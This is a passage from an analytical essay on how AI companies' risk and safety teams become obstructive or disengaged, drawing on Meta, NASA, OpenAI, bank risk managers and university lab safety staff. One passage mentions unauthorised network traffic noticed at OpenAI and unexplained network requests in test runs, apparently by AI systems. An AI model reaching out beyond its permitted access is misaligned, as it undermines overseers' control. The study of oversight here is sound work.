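In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Protti told staff that consistent, automated processes had produced more accurate results than individual manual reviews. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), summarising a New York Times report, says that executives' frustration with the team for slowing down products was a likely reason. Radical Compliance offers a more charitable explanation, which could also be true, that Meta had grown chaotically in the early 2020s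 but now had better processes and needed fewer people to run them.

By March 2026, Meta had expanded its privacy review into a risk review that also covered safety and security. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) reports that the company carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact projects. Protti says the system finds problems earlier and applies standards more consistently, but gives no figures for errors or delays before and after the change.

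Meta may have needed automation even if its reviewers were not obstructive. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that code changes to Meta's internal software platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year. Improvements that reached users rose far less, so the number of reviews probably did not triple, but even a modest increase can overwhelm a team already near its limit. However, Meta has overestimated how much staff work AI can do. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs because its AI agents had achieved less than it expected. That plan covered the company in general, not risk review specifically.

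Hunton's *CIPL Publishes Report on How AI-Powered Tools Can Improve Compliance Outcomes* (2026) describes a November report that drew on workshops co-hosted by a Meta unit. The report recommends automating low-risk, high-volume tasks first, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. In 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false public statements about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Because the ruling concerned public statements, it does not show that product reviews had failed, but it gives any remaining reviewer another reason to be careful.

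### Telling obstruction from caution

A high rate of holds doesn't show whether a risk team is obstructive or has good judgement, and other records are more informative. A team that stops 40 of 100 releases is doing its job well if 35 of those 40 were dangerous, but badly if only two were. Even a large share of mistaken refusals can be worthwhile, as Berg's mortgage study suggests.

| What to measure | More likely with obstruction | More likely with justified caution |
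|---|---|---|
| Review time by level of risk | Low-risk work takes almost as long as high-risk work | Low-risk work passes quickly |
| Holds changed on appeal | Neutral reviewers reverse many | Neutral reviewers uphold most |
| Requirements retired | The list only grows | The team drops requirements that no longer help |
| Work found outside review | Mostly harmless work whose owners gave up waiting | Little work, or work whose owners feared a refusal |

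A company should measure separately how long a proposal waits for review and how long someone works on it. If a low-risk proposal waits three weeks for a 30-minute review, the team may have too few people, and complaints are better directed to the chief executive who set its budget than to the reviewers. If the team spends three weeks working on a low-risk proposal, the review requirements are probably excessive.

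Appeals can be a misleading guide to whether a risk team is too strict, because people appeal only when they expect to win or can risk annoying the team. A better test is to take a random sample of, say, 50 held models and 50 approved ones, and give the evidence available at the time to experienced reviewers who don't know the original decisions. If they would have released 30 of the held models and held only two of the approved ones, the team is probably too strict. If they disagree with about as many approvals as holds, the problem is inconsistency, and making the team more lenient would not solve it.

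Retiring requirements takes some care too. A test that has found nothing in 500 reviews may still be worth keeping, because the true rate of problems could be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence). The company could reasonably drop the test if the fault it checks for is minor. If the fault could kill people, 0.6% may be far too high a risk, and it might be better to make the test cheaper or limit it to models that could plausibly have the fault.

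A company could find projects that skipped review by comparing its list of approvals with its records of launches and large computing jobs. It should then ask staff why each project skipped review, and perhaps promise not to punish those who answer honestly. Finding many such projects would not establish that the reviewers were too strict, because staff also bypass reviewers whom nobody takes seriously.

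### Complaints from the people under review

Most complaints of obstruction come from people whose work the reviewers check and who benefit if the checks become weaker. The executives reportedly frustrated with Meta's risk team wanted to launch products. The researchers who counted the hours that ethics boards took were trying to run the study under review, and the security studies relied on employees' accounts of rules they had broken themselves. An AI company that acted on every such complaint would soon have no effective reviewers.

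This is a good reason not to accept the complaints without evidence, but the reviewers have an interest too. Some critics of Meta's plan had careers in the kind of review it was reducing.

The measurements help because the two explanations predict different results. If product managers are complaining only because they dislike being checked, low-risk work should pass quickly, complaints should cluster around high-risk projects, and neutral reviewers should uphold most of the holds. If the team is obstructive, harmless work should also be slow, and blind reviewers should overturn many of the holds.

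Meta could have tested its claim this way before it changed the system, by sending a sample of old holds to neutral reviewers. It can still learn from its audits of automated decisions. If human auditors rarely reverse automated approvals, and serious incidents have not become more common, the old reviews were probably delaying a lot of harmless work. Frequent reversals would suggest that executives had mistaken necessary caution for obstruction. Faster launches alone would not show which is true, since removing a useful check also saves time.

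Someone outside the review and product teams should compile these figures. Otherwise, reviewers could class slow cases as high-risk so that their delays seem justified, and product teams could class risky projects as routine to make the delays look excessive.

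## How risk teams become disengaged

A risk team can stop affecting decisions while still holding meetings, completing forms and signing approvals. This disengagement usually starts when the team's objections fail, either because an executive overrules them or because they come after the company has announced a release date. The staff who raised them conclude that objecting is pointless. The most capable, who can most easily find other jobs, leave. Those who stay investigate less, so they have less evidence for objections, and approval becomes routine.

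A reviewer can become disengaged through a series of decisions that each make sense to her. Suppose she values the time and goodwill she loses by objecting at 1, and changing a decision at 5. She should object whenever she has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. If managers reject her first few objections, she may put her chances at 15% and stop objecting, which her managers take as agreement. She could go on believing this long after a more receptive manager arrives, because she would have to object again to find out she was wrong.

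### Procedures without effect

A company may keep paying for a team it ignores because outsiders expect it to have one. In *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many departments and procedures to look legitimate to investors, governments and the public. The paper lists safety departments among the units that organisations value whether or not anyone can measure what they contribute.

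The procedures an organisation is expected to follow may get in the way of its work. Organisations often respond by decoupling the two, keeping the formal structure while people work as they see fit. This lasts only if nobody looks closely, so managers set vague goals, avoid collecting figures on results and make inspection a formality. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals see their job as treating patients, not curing them, and try to ignore their cure rates. An AI company would do something similar if it counted completed safety reviews but never checked whether they had changed a model.

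*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not carry out its policy. An AI company might promise to test every model before release and then skip some. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but doing so does little to achieve the policy's purpose. The company might run every promised test even though none of them could detect the danger it was worried about.

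Means–ends decoupling, in which a company follows its policies but the policies don't achieve their purpose, is more likely when results are hard to measure and when public pressure makes a broken promise look like a moral failure. Both conditions apply to AI safety. Means–ends decoupling is also harder to detect than policy–practice decoupling, in which a company doesn't follow its policies, because an auditor who compares the company's promises with its records will find that they match. A law that fines companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, as California's does, could reduce policy–practice decoupling without reducing means–ends decoupling.

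After the Columbia accident, an outside panel reviewing NASA's return to flight judged each required change separately. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, seven of the panel's members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) warned that these separate judgments might make the effort as a whole look more successful than it was.

NASA built a strong safety programme after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. By the time of the Columbia accident, most of the programme's important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors, and it remained in name only, according to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*.

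A gap between a company's safety policy and its practice does not have to be deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Under identical pressures, the companies' practices diverged from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without coordinating with each other, some gaps were intentional and others emerged without anyone planning them. An ineffective safety team is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and the executives above it may sincerely believe that it works.

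### Getting used to warning signs

A risk team can also become ineffective even when nobody ignores it, if its members come to accept results that once alarmed them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. In this process, departures from a norm, such as a safety rule, gradually become normal within an organisation.

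In the years before the Challenger accident, each time engineers found damage to the booster seals, they worked out the cause and tried to fix it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle kept returning safely, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

The safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

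Diane Vaughan traces the Challenger accident to causes that predate the usual explanation, which is that managers under schedule pressure overrode their engineers. In an interview with the ASA Culture Section, *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018), she said that a belief in acceptable risk had formed among the people doing the work, encouraged by the organisation's emphasis on production and the professional culture that engineers had absorbed in training. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy.

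The two explanations are compatible. Years of accepting damaged seals help explain why the engineers had so little evidence to present on the eve of the launch, and the pressure in that meeting helps explain why their company gave in. But if Vaughan is right, less forceful managers might only have delayed the accident, because the engineers themselves had helped establish what counted as acceptable.

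The idea is much harder to apply before an accident than after one. Every organisation has to learn that some odd results are harmless, and it is usually right. But it matters whether staff have found out why a result is harmless or know only that it has not hurt anyone yet. A safety team could protect itself by writing down a limit when it first accepts an anomaly. For example, it might tolerate up to five unexplained network requests in 10,000 test runs and stop the runs if there are more. Raising the limit would then take a deliberate decision.

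Normalisation might explain why OpenAI's engineers did not act on the unauthorised network traffic they noticed in May 2026, but they may equally have been busy or have misread the logs. The public accounts do not establish that they had grown used to such traffic.

### A simulation of NASA's technical authority

In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) studied how a well-designed safety function might decay over decades. They built a computer simulation of the independent technical authority that NASA set up after the Columbia accident to control safety requirements and waivers. Their results come from this simulation, not from observations of NASA.

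The method, system dynamics, represents an organisation as a set of quantities that raise or lower one another over time. The researchers began with a simple model of the years before the accident. In it, pressure to launch led to more launches, and success raised expectations, which added to the pressure. Fixing problems made people complacent, so they put less effort into safety. Safety work also delayed launches, which gave managers another reason to cut it. Accidents usually follow such cuts only after years, so the cuts seemed harmless and led to more. Risk in the model therefore builds up unnoticed while the programme looks successful, which is when Dulac and colleagues advise examining safety most carefully.

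The model of the technical authority linked nine smaller models, including ones for staffing, safety budgets, launch rates and how NASA learned from incidents. The simulation was run 200 times over about 1,000 months, with the settings for the authority varied randomly by up to 30% in either direction.

In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority quickly became as effective and credible as the model allowed. It then declined slowly, because success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere. The decline levelled off, and risk stayed low for decades.

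The other pattern was a rapid rise followed by a collapse. It occurred when the authority had some combination of too few staff, too little money or support, and no power over operational decisions. Past a certain point, the authority's loss of credibility made it less effective, which reduced its credibility further. The simulated NASA spent more on safety after accidents, but by then the authority had too little credibility to make much difference. Its staff could not keep up with the problems and issued many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

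Workload could speed up the collapse. When incidents increased, staff investigated faster until they reached their limit. Then they cut corners, their solutions got worse, and more incidents followed. The simulation also exposed a weakness in the authority's independence. The engineers who held that authority had their own budgets and managers, but they relied on assistants who also worked for the projects under review and faced the same deadlines as the rest of the project staff.

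Dulac and colleagues looked for signs that would warn of a collapse early enough to prevent it.

| Sign | When it appears in the simulation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers pile up | After risk has begun to rise rapidly | It comes too late to be much of a warning |
| More problems are under investigation | As risk rises | The number stays low if nobody tells the authority about problems |
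| The best engineers stop applying or leave | As the authority loses standing | People also change jobs for pay or family reasons |

They considered recruitment one of the most promising signs, because employees know which jobs in their organisation carry prestige. An AI company's board could ask whether the strongest researchers would accept a two-year post in the risk function, and how many have refused one.

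The simulation cannot confirm its own assumptions. The researchers built it from accident reports, books, articles, interviews and their experience of NASA. They assumed that credibility and effectiveness reinforce each other, so unsurprisingly both sometimes collapse together. The share of runs that succeeded is not the probability that a real technical authority would succeed. *ESMD Final Report*, a later account by the same MIT laboratory, explains that the modellers inserted a serious incident near the end of the runs, and cautions that NASA was reorganising so quickly that the model needed updating. The simulation is most useful as a detailed guess about the order in which things go wrong, which researchers could check against real organisations.

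### Ethics staff without authority

Interviews with technology workers support some of the early steps in this guess. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people and, in 2022, spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Most of the interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without that focus.

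Product teams were mostly friendly but short of time, and they often asked the ethics staff for advice only after they had trained a model and were about to launch it. The ethics staff usually could not require changes, so they had to persuade people. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. Such tactics sometimes worked, depending on who was on the product team. Some ethics staff put their effort into colleagues who cared and stopped dealing with indifferent teams. This is understandable, but the teams that most needed review may have received the least.

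Risk staff also bore the burden of proof. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for evidence that it would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by preventing it. He never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Each reorganisation could undo months of work for people whose influence rested on personal relationships.

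Speaking up carried a personal risk. One participant said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on", because the company's process did not provide for it. Another had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to become a whistleblower if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he saw nothing in place to protect him. Participants thought that people from marginalised groups faced greater risks, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She said Google fired her, while Google said it accepted her resignation.

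These accounts may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Dissatisfied people may have been more willing to talk, but those with the most to lose may have kept quiet, so the sample could be biased in either direction. One director outside the ethics teams denied that his company had a problem. He said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that fairness issues rarely came up because the company was well managed.

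The director's answer could mean that the other controls worked, or that the fairness team was irrelevant to his products. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A team cannot influence managers who don't know it exists, but six replies are too few to generalise from.

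The study is now partly out of date. Its fieldwork took place before AI companies published their first frontier safety frameworks, and safety staff at leading developers now often have written thresholds and more senior leaders. Most of the study's participants also worked on harms such as unfair treatment of different groups of users, not on catastrophic risks. A few already worked under formal rules in 2022, with an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee to approve sensitive uses, and they generally liked these rules. Formal rules may therefore help risk teams get consulted earlier, although they don't guarantee that anyone will act on the teams' advice.

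### The Superalignment team's computing power

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

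Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors, although the team never came close to using its 20% share of computing power. Sam Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In August, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. That promise was easier to keep, because work by many other teams could count towards it.

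The original promise was hard to check, even from inside OpenAI. If the company's computing power tripled every year, it could have kept the promise on either of two readings and still left the team with a very small share by the fourth year. If the team could use a fifth of the July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, its share of the total would fall from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth. If the promise meant a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four years, the share would fall from 5% to 0.2%.

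If Fortune's sources were right, this was policy–practice decoupling. It also fits the simulated collapse, in which a function with too few resources loses its influence and then its best people. But Superalignment was a research team with no approval role, and its leaders may have had other reasons to leave. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and would probably have found it hard to stay, however much computing power his team received.

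### A test without approval

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India, bypassing the joint deployment safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 he had heard that Microsoft had put the unreleased model into its Bing search engine there without the board's approval.

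Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later, so the lack of prior approval is well established. Only Kokotajlo's second-hand account supports the further claim that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

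OpenAI's own directors may have been equally uninformed. According to journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

The safety board may have been right to approve the tests afterwards, if they were small and did no harm. But whether the model was safe enough is a separate question from whether anyone should answer for skipping the review. If a board answers only the first, product teams may learn that they can launch before getting approval without consequences. One case is not enough to show that this happened, and neither company has published how often the board's approval came late.

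### When safety staff leave

Although the number of people who leave is easy to report, it is hard to interpret. A safety team of 30 that normally loses 15% of its members a year will lose seven or more in about one year out of seven by chance alone, and a newspaper could describe that as an exodus.

Some staff losses are too large for chance to be a good explanation. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had left in protest, estimated in Fortune in August 2024 that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and that only about 16 remained. If people decided independently whether to leave, and the normal rate was 15% a year, a loss of that size would happen in fewer than one year in 10,000. Their decisions probably weren't independent, since colleagues often follow one another out. Kokotajlo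 thought people were "individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems.

Later departures are weaker evidence that companies ignore their safety staff. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was frightened by the pace of AI development. His statement was mainly about a race between laboratories and did not describe an objection that OpenAI had overruled.

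Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, but he gave no specific example. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

The same month, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that had helped explain the company's mission to staff and the public. It moved the members to other jobs and described the change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. That explanation is plausible, but the ethics workers found that routine reorganisation can damage a team's influence even when nobody intends it to. Six months later, OpenAI was disputing reports about its Preparedness team.

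Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI recruited its new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026, which would have been difficult if people in the field thought the job was powerless. Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar research, so his move weakened safety work at OpenAI but strengthened it at Anthropic. To tell whether people are leaving because nobody listens, a company would need to know which objections they raised in their last year and how those objections were handled.

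### Near-universal approval

A team that approves 98 of every 100 models may have stopped looking for problems, or it may have the kind of preventive effect that Berg attributed to the bank's risk managers. A company could distinguish the two by planting known flaws in some reviews, with a separate safeguard to keep the flawed models from being released. Reviewers who normally catch 70% of such flaws would catch two or fewer out of ten less than 0.2% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence that they were no longer reading the files carefully. It would not justify blaming them straight away, because they might have stopped after years of being overruled.

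The company should also track what happens to the flaws reviewers find. If reviewers catch eight of ten flaws but managers act on only one, the problem is the managers, and hiring new reviewers or training them better would not help. Those managers may also be the people who decide whether to run the test.

### How the two drifts feed each other

Obstruction and disengagement can each cause the other. Suppose consulting the safety team early in a project takes a product team one week and has a 25% chance of preventing a six-week redesign later. This saves 1.5 weeks of redesign on average, so the consultation is worthwhile. If the safety team adds two weeks of extra tests, the consultation takes three weeks, which is longer than the time it saves, so the product team waits until just before launch.

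The safety team now sees the model too late to suggest a change that would be easy to make, and the chief executive overrides its request for a six-week delay. Like reviewers who discover workarounds, the team becomes more suspicious and adds requirements, which makes early consultation even more burdensome.

Dulac and colleagues recognised part of this cycle. They warned that NASA's technical authority would lose support if it forbade safe work or took too long to decide, which were two of the four general risks they identified for it.

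A risk team can be too slow to clear low-risk products and too quick to approve high-risk ones. It may hold a photo-editing tool for three weeks because no senior manager cares enough to intervene, yet approve the company's most capable model in an afternoon because senior managers are pressing for its release. Its average review time would look reasonable, which is another reason to measure review times separately for each level of risk.

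Managers may say they went around the risk team because it was slow, while the team may say it became strict because managers went around it. Both can be true, and outsiders often cannot tell which came first. No study has followed a single risk team through the whole cycle. The order may matter less than the two sides think, because the company probably has to shorten the team's list of requirements and consult it earlier at the same time. Product teams may still come late out of habit if the company only removes requirements, and the risk team may just apply its long list sooner if it only gets earlier access.

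## How risk staff gain influence over daily work

A veto gives product teams a reason to attend the final review, but much less reason to ask for advice months earlier, when they are making many of the choices that determine whether a model is safe. A risk team that seldom uses its veto therefore needs another way to influence those choices. It has to learn about them in time, and colleagues have to be willing to take its advice without being forced to.

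Researchers have studied how safety staff in laboratories, risk managers in banks and compliance officers in other companies gain influence over daily work. They did not study AI companies, but the staff they observed faced a similar problem. They had to change the habits of people with other priorities and often higher status.

### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared two groups of safety staff at a large American research university. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones, such as viruses and toxins. The two groups had similar expertise, helped laboratories get the licences they needed, and were responsible for making sure researchers followed the law. They shared 71 laboratories, so Huising could see how the same researchers responded to each group.

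The two groups differed mainly in how much menial work they did. The biosafety officers concentrated on expert tasks, such as reviewing research plans and assigning each laboratory a risk level. They left waste, supplies and spills to contractors, other departments and the laboratories themselves, and mostly visited once a year. The health physicists did expert tasks too, but also delivered supplies, checked floors and sinks for contamination, and took away the waste. This brought them into each laboratory two or three times a month.

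While Huising was there, researchers raised seven complaints about the health physicists' rules, and the health physicists settled all seven inside the laboratories. Researchers raised 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, who settled only two. The other 11 reached managers, who made the officers write down their procedures and transferred much of the officers' oversight work to the academic departments. The managers gave one task, the disposal of contaminated needles and broken glass, to the health physicists.

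The health physicists and the biosafety officers both had a rule that laboratory doors must stay closed. Researchers disliked it, and one said that people in her laboratory would have to get up and close the doors about 40 times a day. When a health physicist found a door open, he listened to the complaints, sympathised, repeated the rule and looked in again over the next two days. The biosafety officers reprimanded people at the annual inspection and did not realise how unpopular the rule was. Once the complaints reached managers, the officers admitted that no regulation required closed doors, and the university dropped their version of the rule.

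Regular visits also gave the health physicists information that was not in any document. One of them, who had worked there for 40 years, watched laboratories more closely when people there seemed tense, because they might be close to publishing and more likely to make mistakes. Another group member lent laboratory space during building work to a professor, who later passed on useful information about other departments. The biosafety officers read the laboratories' research papers but knew less about their routines. One officer gave a student the wrong answer about how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material.

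A junior biosafety officer noticed how useful the menial work could be. Contractors told him when waste containers appeared outside laboratories that had never produced such waste, and he discovered several new laboratories this way. A senior colleague saw no need for this because laboratories were supposed to register, but the official records would miss any that didn't.

### What the laboratory study leaves open

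Huising concludes that menial work gave the health physicists "relational authority", the ability to get people to comply voluntarily. The comparison is unusually informative because the two groups had similar formal powers over the same people. But it covers only two groups at one university, and other differences between them may have mattered. Radioactive contamination is usually easy to find and decays over time, while biological material can multiply. Huising considers the known risks similar, but a rule may be easier to defend when staff can show people the contamination with a Geiger counter.

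Researchers needed a licence to use either kind of material, so both groups could also rely on formal authority. The study suggests that such authority achieves less when the people who hold it are rarely present, but it does not show that helpful staff can do without it.

A bigger limitation is that Huising compared complaints and control over work, not accidents or infections. Researchers may have complained less to managers because they followed the health physicists' rules, or because the health physicists were lenient. One health physicist said that if you fix a problem inside a laboratory, "there is no record". The lack of a record saves people embarrassment and makes them more willing to talk, but it also stops managers from seeing when 20 laboratories are making the same mistake.

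The lack of complaints also protected the health physicists from scrutiny, because managers had no occasion to examine how they worked. A risk team could be popular and influential without anyone knowing whether its judgement was good. A company could reduce this problem by having its risk staff record each fault and its cause, but not the names of people who made minor mistakes.

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) draws on six years of observing how an organisation created and ran a system for managing environmental, health and safety risks. No set of rules could anticipate everything that happened, so front-line managers kept the work within an acceptable range close to the rules. They talked openly about the gap between rules and practice, asked questions freely, combined different people's accounts and agreed practical accommodations.

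This describes realistically how people make rules work, but the range they accept can gradually widen, as it did with NASA's booster seals. Someone outside the relationship should therefore check whether the people who agree to accommodations have moved the limit.

### Tools that managers use

Visits take a lot of time, and risk staff may be present for only a small share of a company's decisions. Tools can help them influence the rest. *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) followed risk managers at two UK banks for five years, examining how they built personal connections with decision-makers and how they adopted, used and reworked tools ("toolmaking"). Earlier accounting research had mostly explained experts' influence by their place in the organisation and their personal connections. The study argues that toolmaking also played a central role, because experts have to compete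 with managers' many other sources of information for their attention.

A risk manager has to decide how much a tool should depend on her being present. A credit score lets a loan officer use her expertise without meeting her. In a scenario exercise, she might ask managers what they would do if house prices fell by a third, then challenge their answers. The bank can use the score for thousands of loans a day, but people may misread it, adjust the data behind it or forget who designed it. The exercise gives her a place in the discussion and lets her notice weak answers, but the bank can hold only as many exercises as she has time for.

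Some evidence suggests that relying on numbers alone can limit an expert's influence. Mikes, in *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, studied chief risk officers at fifteen banks and found that those sceptical of risk models gained influence as experts in important decisions. A manager who can get the answer from a model has less reason to ask the person who built it. But the cause may also run the other way, because an officer whom executives already consult risks less by admitting that the models are limited.

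The two kinds of tool can work together. If a company makes 500 changes a week and its risk team can examine 40, an automatic check could clear the simplest 460 and send the other 40 to the team. The risk function should set the cut-off itself because, as with Meta's automated reviews, much depends on who decides which cases are routine.

### Winning acceptance

Colleagues may not use a tool, even a useful one, if they doubt that its makers belong in the discussion. According to *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014), companies hired most ethics and compliance officers to address outside doubts about the company's conduct. The officers then faced serious doubts inside the company about their own role and had to work to gain their colleagues' acceptance.

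*Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) reports on interviews with 40 of these officers. Some avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles, much as the AI ethics staff in the previous section offered to help make a better product. Others justified their budgets by counting the people they had trained or the calls to an ethics hotline. Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, pointed out that more calls could mean that the programme was working or that more people were behaving badly. Doing the job very well is also hard to present as an achievement, because the result is that nothing happens.

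A risk officer who presents every concern as good business may gradually stop raising harms that cost the company nothing, which are the ones product managers have least reason to notice themselves. Using business terms does no harm if the officer still asks for the same things.

Risk staff struggle to gain acceptance partly because they and their colleagues are suspicious of each other. *Growth through ethical identity work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues) found that colleagues saw compliance officers as threatening and the officers felt threatened in return. Officers who respond by keeping their distance would lose the everyday contact that helped the health physicists.

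People in the same organisation can also see the same overseer differently. In *Governing Inside the Organization*, Gray and Silbey (2014) drew on observations of trucking, manufacturing and scientific research, and found that people regarded regulators as a threat, an ally or an obstacle. Their view varied with their expertise, their autonomy at work and how often they dealt with the regulator. Gray and Silbey suggest, as a hypothesis for later research, that these views affect how well organisations comply.

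The regulators in that study were government officials, so applying its categories to a company's own risk team is an inference. Still, the study suggests that an average satisfaction score would be of little use. A senior researcher who meets the safety team twice a year might see it as an obstacle, while an engineer who works with it every week might see it as an ally. A company that surveys its staff should separate the answers by job and by how often people deal with the team.

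### Inside the team or at the centre

The health physicists visited laboratories regularly but worked for a central group with its own leader and professional standards, so the benefits of regular contact do not necessarily favour placing safety specialists inside product teams. Embedded specialists would most closely resemble the safety coordinators whom each academic department hired to oversee its own laboratories.

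These coordinators took the researchers' complaints about closed doors to a manager, and recommended abolishing the biosafety officers' rule when they learned that no law required it. They may have been trying to remove a pointless burden, or siding with their own department against a useful precaution. Huising does not report whether open doors caused any harm, so we cannot tell from the recommendation whether the coordinators had been captured by their department or were exercising sound judgement.

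A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between information about a product team and distance from it. Suppose a specialist inside the team notices 90% of its serious problems but pushes for action on only 60% of those because she shares her colleagues' deadlines. Suppose a central team notices 50% of the problems but pushes for action on 95% of those.

| Arrangement | Serious problems that someone pushes to fix |
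|---|---|
| The specialist decides | 54% |
| The central team relies on what it notices itself | 47.5% |
| The specialist records all she notices, and the central team decides | 85.5% |
| The specialist records only what she would have pushed for, and the central team decides | 51.3% |

The specialist does better than the central team here because how much more she knows outweighs her reluctance to object. If she pushed for action on only half of what she noticed, the central team would do better. Combining the two works best, but only if she writes down the problems she would rather let pass. If she leaves them out, the combination does slightly worse than letting her decide alone.

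The company can automatically copy test logs and incident records to the central team so that the team relies less on her honesty. This would not help with problems that people mention only in conversation, or with ones she no longer notices because she is used to them.

A central team is also better placed to see patterns. If five product teams each find one unexplained network request, the specialist embedded in each team might reasonably dismiss it, while a central team that saw all five would probably investigate. OpenAI divides its preparedness work by subject, which raises a similar question about who combines the findings.

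### Mixed designs

One way to combine the two is a dual reporting line, in which a specialist takes daily tasks from the product team's leader but reports to the head of risk as well. The head of risk should decide the specialist's pay and promotion. The bank studies of reporting lines do not show whether this works, because they covered chief risk officers, not specialists inside teams.

Under this arrangement, the head of risk rarely sees the specialist's daily work and will probably ask the team's leader how she is doing, so the leader's opinion still affects her promotion. The leader may also leave her out of sensitive conversations because she reports to someone else. Instead of relying on the leader's opinion, the head of risk could read samples of her written findings and ask people from several teams about her work.

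Rotation limits how attached a risk specialist becomes to one team, but she needs time to learn each new team's systems. If that takes three months, she spends half of a six-month posting learning, but only a sixth of an 18-month one. The longer posting is more efficient but gives her more time to adopt the team's assumptions.

The health physicists' arrangement avoids some of these problems. Each specialist belongs to the central team but visits several product teams every week and does useful work for them. The specialist may know less about any one team than a full member would, but can compare teams and does not depend on any one team's leader. This seems the most promising design for routine work, partly because it resembles one observed in practice. For decisions that could cause severe harm, the central team should still make its own judgement, using evidence the visiting specialists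 collect.

### Safety researchers on training teams

The applications to AI development that follow are inferences from laboratories and banks, not findings about AI companies.

Menial work on a training team might include repairing broken test code, sorting through strange outputs or taking a night shift to watch a run. A safety researcher who did some of it would probably hear about odd behaviour before it appeared in a report. She would also learn which safety requirements waste the team's time. Half a day a week of this work would take up a tenth of each safety researcher's time, which is a lot, but discovering a problem just before release may be worse.

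AI researchers may be as hard to supervise as academic scientists. Huising and Silbey's *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* attributes the difficulty of governing academic laboratories to professors' high status, work that outsiders find hard to understand, and a loose connection between policy and practice. Leading AI researchers probably have similar status, and their work is at least as hard to understand.

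Such researchers may comply selectively. *Co-opting regulation*, based on 17 months in a bioscience laboratory, describes how scientists used their discretion to fit safety rules to their expert practices. A training team might similarly welcome a test that also finds bugs but neglect one that only produces a record for reviewers. Safety staff could make more of their requirements useful to researchers and focus inspections on those that can't be made useful.

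The main danger is that safety researchers become popular helpers who never object, so the training team's satisfaction with them would be a poor measure of their work.

### Tests that developers run themselves

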